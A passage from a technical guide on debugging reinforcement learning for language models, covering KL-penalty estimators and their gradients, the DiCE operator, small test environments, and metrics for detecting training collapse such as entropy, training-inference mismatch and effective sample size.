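Subtracting the mean gives 0.875 times the exact gradient in both columns. The division multiplies one component by 1.86 and the other by 2.33, so it also changes the direction, and the cosine with the exact gradient is 0.997. This change is part of GRPO, which gives extra weight to hard problems, so correct GRPO code fails a comparison with the gradient of the expected reward. A programmer can switch the division off, test everything else, and then check the divided advantages against a few values calculated by hand.

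### A correct value with a wrong gradient

The opposite failure is harder to notice, because the log looks right. Take again the student from the distillation example that gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so that the KL divergence is 0.511. If $\theta$ is the student's logit for A, the exact gradient is

$$p(1-p)\left[\ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} - \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1}\right] = 0.25 \cdot (-0.588 - 1.609) = -0.549,$$

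so gradient descent should raise the probability of A.

A programmer might sample a token, compute the log-ratio between student and teacher, and use that as the loss. Its average value is 0.511, as it should be. But the teacher's probability is a constant, so differentiation removes it. The derivative is +0.5 if the student drew A and −0.5 if it drew B, regardless of the teacher's probabilities, and its average is 0. The logged KL divergence would be accurate, but the student would learn nothing from the teacher.

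The parameters affect an average over samples by changing both the value computed for each sample and how often each sample occurs. Automatic differentiation of the sampled log-ratio covers only the first effect. For the log-ratio, that effect averages to zero, so the whole gradient of the average comes from the second.

The same problem affects the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the reference model takes the teacher's place. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) discusses how to estimate the value of a KL divergence from samples. Practitioners call the three common estimators K1, K2 and K3. They give the following values in the example, where $u$ is the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's.

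| Estimator | Formula | If A is drawn | If B is drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\ln u$ | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| K2 | $\tfrac12 (\ln u)^2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| K3 | $u - 1 - \ln u$ | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

K1 is the plain log-ratio. K3, which TRL uses for its KL term, adds $u - 1$. The added term averages to zero and reduces the standard deviation from 1.10 to 0.30 here. K3 therefore looks like the better choice for logging, but these figures don't measure the quality of its gradient.

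### Reward or loss

Programmers put these estimators in either the reward or the loss. In the reward, the software subtracts the estimate times the KL weight and treats the estimate as a constant, so the gradient includes only the effect of changing how often each sample occurs. In the loss, the software adds the estimate and differentiates it, so the gradient includes only the effect of changing the estimate's value for each sample. The table gives the average gradient of the penalty for the student above and for one that has overshot the teacher by giving A a probability of 0.95.

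| Estimator and placement | Student at 0.5 | Student at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.549 | +0.035 |
| K1 in the reward | −0.549 | +0.035 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | −0.549 | +0.035 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.400 | +0.050 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.149 | −0.015 |
| K3 in both | −0.549 | +0.035 |

K2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. K3, when used as a loss, has the gradient of the forward KL divergence. It still pulls the student towards the teacher whether the student's probability is above or below the teacher's, but with a different strength than K2.

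K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in the last column. The student already gives B too little probability, 0.05 instead of 0.1. K3 is positive whether a token is too likely or too unlikely, and here it is 0.307 for B and only 0.001 for A. Subtracting it from the reward therefore makes B even rarer, which pushes the policy away from the reference model and increases the deduction the next time B appears.

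Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, describe an option in verl, a widely used training library, that combines K3's value with K2's gradient:

$$\text{K2} - \mathrm{sg}(\text{K2}) + \mathrm{sg}(\text{K3}).$$

The first two terms cancel in the forward pass, and the last has no gradient. In the example, the combination's printed value averages 0.511 and its gradient is −0.549. For answers of several tokens, however, both K2 in the loss and this combination omit a token's effect on later KL divergences, as does the per-token shortcut in distillation. The enumerated answers need at least two tokens because a test with one-token answers can't reveal this omission.

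All these results assume that the current policy produced the samples. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 otherwise estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL divergence. If the student's probability moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and the software reuses the old samples, K3 averages 0.365, but the KL divergence is 0.311.

### Tang and Munos on small and large KL divergences

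Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, tested these gradients on a problem with 100 possible actions, where they could compute the exact gradient. As they averaged over more samples, the error of the correct estimates kept falling, while the errors of the estimates with K1 or K3 in the loss levelled off. Checking whether the error keeps falling with more samples is useful when there are too many combinations of samples to list.

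The next experiment used each gradient to try to bring a policy closer to a reference. With K1 in the loss, the KL divergence rose, probably because the updates were pure noise. With K3 in the loss, it fell, but more slowly than with a correct gradient.

K3 in the loss also leads to a different policy once there is a reward. Suppose the reference model picks the rewarded action 10 percent of the time. With a KL weight of 0.5, the intended objective is highest when the policy picks it 45 percent of the time, but K3 in the loss leads to 59 percent. With a weight of 0.1, the intended figure is 99.96 percent, but K3 leads to 91 percent. K3's result is too high in the first case and too low in the second, so simply making the penalty stronger or weaker can't correct the mistake.

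Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of K3 in the loss incidental. It comes entirely from the term $u - 1$, which is there to reduce noise. In the example, multiplying that term by 0, 1 or 2 leaves the average value at 0.511 but gives an average gradient of 0, −0.4 or −0.8 respectively.

Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave much the same reward for a given KL divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion one, the KL divergence was large. K3 in the loss reduced it only a little, the correct per-token gradient reduced it more, and including the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest. Thinking Machines Lab saw no benefit from including that effect, but Tang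 and Munos did not measure accuracy. They measured only the KL divergence over whole answers, which the full gradient minimises.

### Which placements were stable

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss. Their toy model generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the probability of the next 1 depends on how many ones came before. The model has only two parameters and an exact formula for the KL gradient. In 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only K1 in the reward had an average gradient close to the exact one, and K3 in the reward was the furthest off.

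They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, with the RLOO baseline and KL weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

- K1 in the reward was stable.
- K1 in the loss was unstable at some KL weights for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. Its gradient averages to zero, so Shah and colleagues suspect that the noise caused the instability.
- K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every KL weight in both models.
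- K3 in the loss was biased yet stable, which fits its pull towards the reference model from both sides.

A wrong gradient therefore doesn't always ruin a run, and a stable run is no evidence that the gradient is right.

Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss. With a KL weight of 0.05, the relative gains for Qwen were 6.2 percent on mathematics and 19.1 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama they were 15.9 and 3.7 percent. In a shorter run with Qwen, putting K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat K3 in the loss alone.

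The gradient may not explain all of that gap. Shah and colleagues sampled test answers at temperature 1, and the Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy, so the gap might shrink at a lower temperature, as the gap in Zucchet and Linderman's distillation experiments did. Stronger KL penalties reduced accuracy with both placements. In a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a KL penalty worked best.

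The advice to put K1 in the reward also depends on the rest of the method. Yao and colleagues used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and all three Qwen3 models they trained with a KL penalty in the reward collapsed. They explain that the penalty distorts the objective by changing the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, their summed log-ratios are 1 through 8, and the KL weight is 0.001. The penalties differ by at most 0.007, but after the division the answer with the smallest penalty has an advantage of +1.53, close to the +1.73 that a correct answer gets in a group with two correct ones. Lowering the KL weight doesn't change this, because the division cancels it.

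Yao and colleagues instead compute the GRPO advantage from the original reward, then subtract from each token's advantage the weighted log-ratios of that token and all later ones. On all six benchmarks, their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts when trained this way than when trained with a KL term in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the KL term in the loss on four of the six, twice by a very small margin.

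### An operator that keeps value and gradient correct

A programmer can also build a surrogate whose value and gradient are both right. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, introduced the operator

$$m = \exp\big(\tau - \mathrm{sg}(\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all sampled choices that influenced a reward or cost. The exponent is 0 in the forward pass, so $m = 1$. In the backward pass the derivative of $m$ is $m\,\nabla\tau$, the gradient of the log-probability. Multiplying a cost $c$ by $m$ leaves its value unchanged and gives the gradient

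$$\nabla(m\,c) = m\,(c\,\nabla\tau + \nabla c).$$

The first term accounts for the change in how often each sample occurs, and the second for the change in its cost. With K3 as the cost, the terms average −0.149 and −0.400 in the student–teacher example, and their sum is the correct −0.549. DiCE automatically produces the combination that Shah and colleagues obtained by putting K3 in both places.

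The factor $m$ remains after differentiation, so the second derivative is correct too. An ordinary surrogate can get the second derivative wrong because it treats the cost as a constant. Foerster and colleagues give the example of the objective $1 + \theta - 2\theta^2$, whose second derivative is −4, while repeated use of the ordinary surrogate gives −2. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative to choose its step. Starting from $\theta = 0.5$, it reaches the maximum at 0.25 in one step with the correct value, but with −2 it alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever.

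Foerster and colleagues checked their operator on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The expected reward has an exact formula, so they could compare their estimates with exact derivatives. With 100,000 samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact gradient and 0.97 with the exact second derivatives. But correlation ignores scale, so it would not reveal an error such as the factor of 0.875.

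DiCE has not become the default for training language models, partly because ordinary training uses only first derivatives, which a simpler surrogate already provides. Second derivatives matter mainly in specialised work, such as training one agent to anticipate how another will learn. Van Krieken and colleagues note that DiCE also has high variance, because it applies the log-derivative estimator directly. Their framework, Storchastic, lets the programmer choose a different estimator for each sampling step and extends variance reduction to higher derivatives.

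The correct value also adds little to the log, because training software already logs the mean reward. DiCE allows a baseline $b$ through the extra term $(1-m)\,b$, which is 0 in the forward pass, so the loss for the group with two correct answers out of eight would be −0.25, the negative of the mean reward. TRL's GRPO code already uses an equivalent of the operator, a probability divided by its stop-gradient copy, and its loss is 0 only because it multiplies $m$ by the advantage instead of the reward. Because $m$ is always 1 in value, it can't replace PPO's importance ratio after the first update on a batch.

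### Small environments with known answers

The enumeration test doesn't cover the code that samples text, reads the reward or moves data between programs. Short training runs on trivial tasks can test those parts. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to an open-source library, describes a series of such tasks, each adding one difficulty, so the first task on which training fails helps to locate the fault.

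| Task | What a failure points to |
|---|---|
| The reward is always 1 | The value network's loss |
| The reward depends on the observation | How the value network learns |
| The reward comes later | Discounting |
| The reward depends on the action, with one fixed observation | The policy loss or its updates |
| The right action depends on the observation | The interaction of the parts, batching or settings |

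For language models, the first task is to output one fixed digit. In the second, the model receives a digit and must output its remainder after division by 3, plus 1, so the answer for 5 is 3. The third applies the same rule to the sum of two digits. The last is a multi-turn game in which the model moves left or right along a line to reach a target. AgileRL recommends starting with short runs and continuing only when accuracy is high and stable.

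In the first three tasks, the model gets the full reward if the right digit appears anywhere in its text, so a model that always writes "123" would get a perfect reward regardless of the prompt. Some of AgileRL's test scripts require an exact match instead, which is safer.

These tasks can miss errors that enumeration finds. A policy can learn to produce the right digit even if its gradient is 12.5 percent too short or its KL penalty has no effect. To test the penalty by training, an engineer can set all rewards to zero, start the policy away from the reference model, and measure the exact KL divergence on a small vocabulary. The divergence should fall steadily to zero. With K1 in the loss, it would drift instead, as Tang and Munos found with 100 actions. K3 in the loss would pass this test, because without a reward it leads to the same policy as the correct gradient. Only the comparison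 with exact slopes would show that its gradient is different.

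## Watching a reinforcement learning run for collapse

A loss function that passes every test before a run can still lead to failure hundreds of steps later, because the policy, its answers and the software's numerical errors all change during training. The printed loss rarely gives any warning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) reports that failures in PPO training were visible in the perplexity and length of the answers and in the KL divergence from the starting model, but not in the reward and loss curves. Engineers still log these quantities, although many log entropy instead of perplexity. The logarithm of a model's perplexity on its own text estimates its entropy.

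Few papers define collapse exactly. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsing at a given step if, within the next 50 updates, the reward drops below half its value at that step and stays there for at least 10 consecutive updates. An engineer can apply this rule only in hindsight. It also misses some failures, such as a reward that slides from 0.6 to 0.35, or a run that stops learning while its reward stays level.

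### What to log

In the table, $\pi$ is the current policy in the training software, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy in the same software at the time of sampling, and $\mu$ is the policy that generated the answers, as the sampling software computes it. The weight $w_i$ is the importance ratio $\pi/\mu$ for a whole answer.

| Quantity | Formula | Healthy | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v)$, averaged over tokens | Level or slowly falling | Steep fall or sharp rise |
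| KL to the reference model | Mean of $\ln \pi - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ on fresh answers | Slow rise | Sudden jump |
| Training-inference mismatch | Mean of $\ln \mu - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}$, or standard deviation of $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ | Small and level | Steady growth |
| Share of clipped samples | Share whose ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$ with a positive advantage, or below $1-\varepsilon$ with a negative one | Level | Steep rise |
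| Effective sample size | $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ | Near the number of answers | Fall towards 1 |
| Gradient norm | Square root of the sum of squared gradient components | Level | Spikes, steady growth, or near zero |
| Answer length | Mean number of tokens, and share of answers cut off | Gradual change | Sudden surge |
| Same-reward groups | Groups with a single reward value, divided by all groups | Many mixed groups | Near 1 |

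Most of these signals have no universal threshold. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports clipped shares of 0.12 to 0.35 percent with GRPO, which clips single tokens. With GSPO, which computes one ratio per answer and clips whole answers, the share was 8.5 to 15 percent, yet the GSPO runs were more stable. An engineer should therefore compare a run with its own early steps or with an earlier run on the same settings.

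Training software often caps the gradient norm, commonly at 1.0. The log should show the norm before capping, because capping hides spikes.

### When a zero loss means a dead run

The share of groups whose answers all earn the same reward shows whether a model trained with GRPO is learning. The policy loss doesn't, because it prints 0 by construction. In a group with mixed rewards, the advantages cancel in the loss but not in the update. When all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the group then has no loss and no gradient, apart from any KL penalty.

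If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $g$ independent answers in a group get the same reward with probability $p^g + (1-p)^g$.

| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the success rate below which most groups give no signal. This threshold is 8.3 percent for groups of eight and 4.2 percent for groups of sixteen, so doubling the group size only halves it.

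The software has to count same-reward groups directly, because the average success rate isn't enough to work out their share of a whole dataset. If a model solves half of the problems 2 percent of the time and the other half 98 percent of the time, its average is 50 percent, but 85 percent of its groups of eight have identical rewards and are useless. The standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch can't be used instead, since in this example it is 0.5, the highest value possible. The software should count the groups before discarding any, because some methods throw same-reward groups away and sample new ones.

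A run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with groups of four, shows what a dead run looks like. Entropy crashed to 0.69 at step 4. From step 21 the policy loss was exactly 0, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, because the four answers in each group were nearly identical. The forum user whose GRPO loss also printed as zero had a gradient norm between 0.066 and 0.125. In the dead run, entropy later recovered to 1.27, the second-highest final value in a series of five runs, because the KL penalty was pulling the policy back towards the reference model. Anyone who checked only the final entropy would have thought the run was healthy. (An optimiser such as Adam scales up small gradients, which may be how such a weak one could still move the policy.)

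It also matters whether the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that neither kind of group gives a gradient, but in an all-correct group the model has found a solution. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight and found same-reward groups in 58.8 percent of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.8 percent late in the run. This figure combines both kinds of group, and a model that is getting better at mathematics will produce more all-correct ones, so the rise may not be the worsening failure that the paper takes it to be.

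*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong groups and performance across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. A strong correlation is expected, since the share of problems a model never solves is itself a measure of performance. Logging all-wrong and all-correct groups separately is still useful, because they call for opposite changes to the data. According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), loss and accuracy curves both look stable while updates lose their effect.

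### Why the sampler and the trainer must agree

Training-inference mismatch starts with small rounding errors. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Formats with fewer bits make these errors larger. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks (experts), a tiny numerical difference can also change which experts process a token.

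Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why such small differences matter. The paper comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. A reward belongs to a whole answer $y$, so an exact correction would use the importance ratio of the whole answer. If $1+\delta_t$ is the ratio for token $t$, then

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

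The approximation drops all products of two or more $\delta$s. Multiplying the right-hand side by the reward and differentiating gives the gradient of the token-level surrogate that most software uses. The surrogate is therefore a first-order approximation to the expected reward that is accurate only while the ratios are close to 1.

For long answers, each token's ratio must be very close to 1 for the token-level surrogate's gradient to approximate the exact gradient. The exact gradient weights every token by the ratio of the whole answer, while the surrogate weights each token only by its own ratio. If the ratio is 1.0001 for each of 1,000 tokens, the exact weight is 1.105, about 10 percent more than the surrogate's. If each ratio is 1.001, the exact weight is 2.72. In real answers some ratios are above 1 and others below, so the errors partly cancel.

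Each token's ratio is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} \times \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

The left factor is the training-inference mismatch, and the right one is staleness, which grows when the software makes several updates on one batch or trains on answers from an older policy. An engineer should log them separately because they have different remedies. Higher numerical precision reduces mismatch, whereas clipping and fresher data limit staleness.

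### The Qwen team's experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with rewards of 0 or 1. They deliberately made the mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers in the sampler and 16-bit numbers in the trainer. Each update used 1,024 answers, and the experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

With one update per batch, staleness is zero and only mismatch remains. The basic policy gradient with a correction for mismatch, which multiplies each token's term by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, was the most stable and reached the highest accuracy. Without the correction, the run soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. Breaking the approximation doesn't always cause a collapse. Dividing each answer's loss by its length also breaks it, but runs that did this stayed stable and only ended with lower accuracy.

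The team also tried routing replay, in which the trainer reuses recorded expert selections instead of computing them again. With one update per batch, replaying the sampler's selections clearly reduced the measured mismatch but didn't improve accuracy, and the run without the correction still failed quickly. A low measured mismatch therefore doesn't guarantee stability. The team suspects that replay introduces its own bias, because it trains the model with experts that the model would not have selected.

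Runs with several updates per batch needed both clipping and routing replay. With two or four updates, leaving out either one led to early collapse. Replaying the trainer's own earlier routing choices worked best with two updates, but with four or eight it eventually became unstable, and replaying the sampler's choices worked better. All the stable recipes reached similar peak accuracy, so the main benefit of stability was that training could continue.

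### How mismatch grows

Dong and colleagues found that the rounding errors between the trainer and the sampler grow during training, even though the trainer copies its weights to the sampler at every step. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of the token ratio $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$. Over the same number of updates, it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

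A deviation of 0.0266 per token adds up over a long answer. If the errors of different tokens were independent, the log-ratio of an 8,000-token answer would have a standard deviation of 2.4, and an error of that size would change the answer's weight by a factor of 11. At the start of the run, the factor would have been 3.6.

Dong and colleagues attribute the growing mismatch to what they call objective-level hacking. If the loss systematically gives some tokens too much or too little weight, the policy can improve the distorted objective without earning more reward, while moving to parameters where the two programs disagree more. To test this, they started from GSPO, with which the mismatch didn't grow, and multiplied the weight of every token whose probability was below 0.1. A factor of 1.2 made the mismatch grow, and factors of 2 and 3 made it grow faster. Setting the weight to zero had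 a similar effect. Random weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 had no effect, so the growth seems to come from bias in the weights rather than noise.

Clipping also changes token weights. In their GRPO runs, a tighter upper limit on the ratio (1.2 instead of 1.28) made mismatch grow faster, so tighter clipping isn't necessarily safer. This is consistent with the Qwen team's result, which compared clipping with no clipping. Dong and colleagues also warn that the damage is often permanent. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data didn't prevent the collapse.

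In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem to noisy gradients and large updates. When they trained Qwen3-4B with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, and the mismatch and gradient norm rose. Lowering the learning rate tenfold suppressed the mismatch, so rounding alone could not have been the cause.

The earliest warning Zhang and colleagues saw was a surge in answer length around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. They prove that the gradient error due to mismatch is at most a constant times the square of the length, so the bound grows ninefold when the length triples. To prevent collapse, they halve the learning rate at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its initial value. The interval is 1.8 times the step at which the surge happened, so the 4-billion-parameter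 model had its first cut at step 204. This kept mismatch and the gradient norm under control in both models tested. They chose the factor of 1.8 from their own experiments, so it may not suit other runs.

A surge in response length is an ambiguous sign, since longer reasoning often helps a model solve problems. It is a reason to look more closely at the mismatch and the answers.

### Stale data and effective sample size

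Asynchronous training saves time by sampling new answers while the trainer is still updating on old ones. The importance ratios then spread out, and a few answers can dominate an update. The effective sample size measures this. Four answers with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of

$$\frac{(0.7+0.1+0.1+0.1)^2}{0.7^2 + 3 \cdot 0.1^2} = \frac{1}{0.52} \approx 1.9,$$

so the update is about as noisy as one based on two equally weighted answers.

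Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the effective sample size while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with answers up to 10 updates old. It declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one then rose sharply, and reward and validation accuracy fell sharply. In another run, with long conversations and tool use, the gradient norm spiked briefly just before the collapse.

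One method scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size, measured relative to its value on fresh data. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves. Together with a baseline that reduces noise, this kept training stable on answers up to 128 updates old.

The effective sample size doesn't show when all the weights are equally small. If all four answers have a weight of 0.01, it is 4, the best possible value, although the current policy would almost never write any of them. Engineers should also log the average weight, which should stay near 1. They should compute both from the raw weights as well, because many methods cap large weights, which makes the weights look more even. With weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 1.06, but after a cap at 8 it is 1.8.

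### Making the sampling policy the target

Most remedies for mismatch aim to improve the policy in the training software. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that this is the wrong target, because users get their answers from the sampling software. If $J$ is the expected reward and $k$ counts the updates, the change that matters is

$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\big] + \big[J(\pi_k) - J(\mu_k)\big].$$

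Suppose an update raises the success rate of the trainer's version of the policy from 51 to 53 percent but lowers that of the sampler's version, which is the one people use, from 50 to 49 percent. The three brackets are then −4, +2 and +1 percentage points, which add up to the sampler's 1-point loss.

To improve the sum of the last two brackets, Liang and colleagues correct the loss for mismatch. They estimate the remaining bracket after each update by sampling answers to validation problems and computing

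$$\hat T = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i A_i.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios between trainer and sampler. If $\hat T$ falls below a small negative tolerance, the software undoes the update. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, ratios of 1.01 for correct answers and 0.99 for wrong ones give $\hat T = -0.0087$. The trainer assigns higher probabilities to the correct answers and lower probabilities to the wrong ones than the sampler does, so part of the apparent gain exists only in the training software.

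This expression has the form of a GRPO loss without clipping. Its value is informative here because the ratio compares two programs on validation answers, whereas the usual GRPO ratio is 1 by construction at the first update.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen3 models with an 8-bit sampler. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 66.7 percent accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for standard GRPO. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 54.0 percent with the method and 50.9 percent with GRPO. Only the runs with the new method stayed stable to the end. Undoing updates without correcting the loss prevented collapse in the larger model but lowered its accuracy to 62.8 percent.

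The method's benefit doesn't seem to come simply from making fewer updates. A run that undid 67 percent of its updates at random still collapsed, while one that used $\hat T$ and undid 53.5 percent stayed stable. The $\hat T$ test takes a lot of compute because every update requires a new set of validation answers. It also estimates only one of the three brackets, so it doesn't guarantee that the sampling policy improves. It doesn't replace the mismatch measure either, since $\hat T$ moved in the favourable direction during training even as the mismatch grew.

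### Rising entropy at collapse

YSS and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on mathematics and question-answering tasks. In all four combinations they examined, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. By their definition, the collapses came at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600.

They then tested whether controlling entropy prevents collapse. For a sampled token with probability $p_s$, advantage $A$ and importance ratio $\rho$, they estimate how much an update with learning rate $\eta$ will change the entropy $H$ at that position:

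$$\widehat{\Delta H} = -\eta\, \rho A \Big[\, p_s \ln p_s - \sum_j p_j^2 \ln p_j + H\Big(p_s - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) \Big].$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\eta$, $\rho$ and $A$ are all 1. If the policy sampled the unlikely token, the estimated change in entropy is +0.356, because rewarding that token spreads the probability more evenly. If it sampled the likely one, the estimate is −0.040. With a negative advantage, both signs reverse.

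The experiments left out $\eta$ and removed every token whose estimate was above 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the task. Entropy stayed under control, and all four runs were stable until they ended. When the filter also removed tokens with estimates below −0.1, training collapsed earlier than it did without any filter. For Gemma on one mathematics dataset, it collapsed at about step 250 instead of 500. This rules out the explanation that the first filter helps only because it leaves fewer tokens to train on.

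The experiments are good evidence that rising entropy contributes to these collapses. They don't show how common such collapses are, because YSS and colleagues deliberately chose clipping ranges that lead to collapse. They capped the importance ratio at 10 instead of the usual 1.2. The threshold also needs tuning. Training on the question-answering task stayed stable with a threshold of 0.1 but collapsed at about step 700 with 0.2.

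### Falling entropy before failure

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked programming solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers before reinforcement learning from 15.1 to 18.7 percent but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The order reversed after reinforcement learning, when the chance of solving a problem in ten attempts peaked at 81 percent for the version with the least fine-tuning and 48 percent for the one with the most.

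During GRPO, entropy fell by 37 percent in the first of these versions and by 78 percent in the second. By step 200, only 2 percent of the second version's attempts at test problems succeeded. Aphale and Liu estimate that in 85 percent of its groups at that point, every answer received the same reward. This estimate is based on the assumption that the model's success rate on every training problem equaled its average on the test, not on a count of actual groups. They attribute the failure to a cycle in which low entropy makes the answers in a group alike, so their rewards are alike too, the gradient vanishes, and the policy can't recover.

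The proposed check has two stages. The first flags a version as at risk if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18, and the second flags a run as failing if entropy drops by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Both stages flag the worst version but miss the second-worst, which had an entropy of 0.192 before reinforcement learning and a drop of only 28 percent between those steps in the run used to set the thresholds. The first stage also flags the second-best version.

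Higher entropy alone is not enough either. Fine-tuning the worst version with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all tokens, lowered the peak further, to 21 percent.

The two findings are compatible because the runs failed in different ways. When entropy falls too far, the policy repeats itself and the groups stop providing a training signal, so learning stalls. In the runs of YSS and colleagues, updates moved probability onto unlikely tokens until the policy no longer produced good answers reliably. The difference was probably due to the settings. Aphale and Liu used an upper ratio limit of 1.28 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while YSS and colleagues used a limit of 10, a learning rate ten times higher, and four updates per batch.

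Using the same model, Dong and colleagues saw entropy decline in their GRPO runs and surge in some of the runs with distorted token weights. An alarm for entropy therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit. These limits depend on how the software measures entropy. Aphale and Liu measured it only for the first token of an answer, whereas YSS and colleagues averaged it over all tokens.

### Which signal moves first

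The studies disagree on the order of the signals, and few of them give a lead in steps.

| Study | Run | Order of events | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Length surged, then accuracy collapsed as mismatch rose | About 200 steps for length |
| Dong and colleagues | 30-billion mixture-of-experts model | Mismatch grew before entropy and gradient norm looked abnormal | Not given in steps |
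| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B on stale data | Effective sample size fell, then KL rose and reward dropped | Not given in steps |
| YSS and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B | Entropy rose as reward collapsed | None |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Entropy was low before the run, then fell along with accuracy | Visible before the run |

Dong and colleagues call mismatch the earliest indicator, but their most detailed examination of the order in which indicators change comes from runs where they distorted the token weights to make mismatch grow. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, mismatch became obvious only around the time of the collapse. Model type may partly explain this difference, since mismatch grows much faster in mixture-of-experts models. The effective sample size is most useful with stale data, because on fresh data without mismatch all weights are 1 and it can't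 fall.

### One practitioner's thresholds

Verma gives concrete alarm levels in the failure catalogue's chapter on training dashboards, and calls them starting points. They come from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, so they are case reports rather than results from controlled experiments. In these runs, problems usually appeared in other metrics 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve broke.

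The most useful warning was entropy falling from about 0.4 to below 0.05. Verma recommends intervening once entropy has been below 0.10 for about 10 consecutive steps. The suggested ceiling for the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.5, but this depends on whether the KL is summed over the answer or averaged per token. For a 500-token answer, the sum is 500 times the average.

The catalogue also describes several patterns over time:

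- Entropy and the spread of rewards fell together over steps 20 to 50, and the answers in each group became identical. Verma blames clipping that limits increases in a token's probability too strictly, and suggests raising the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28.
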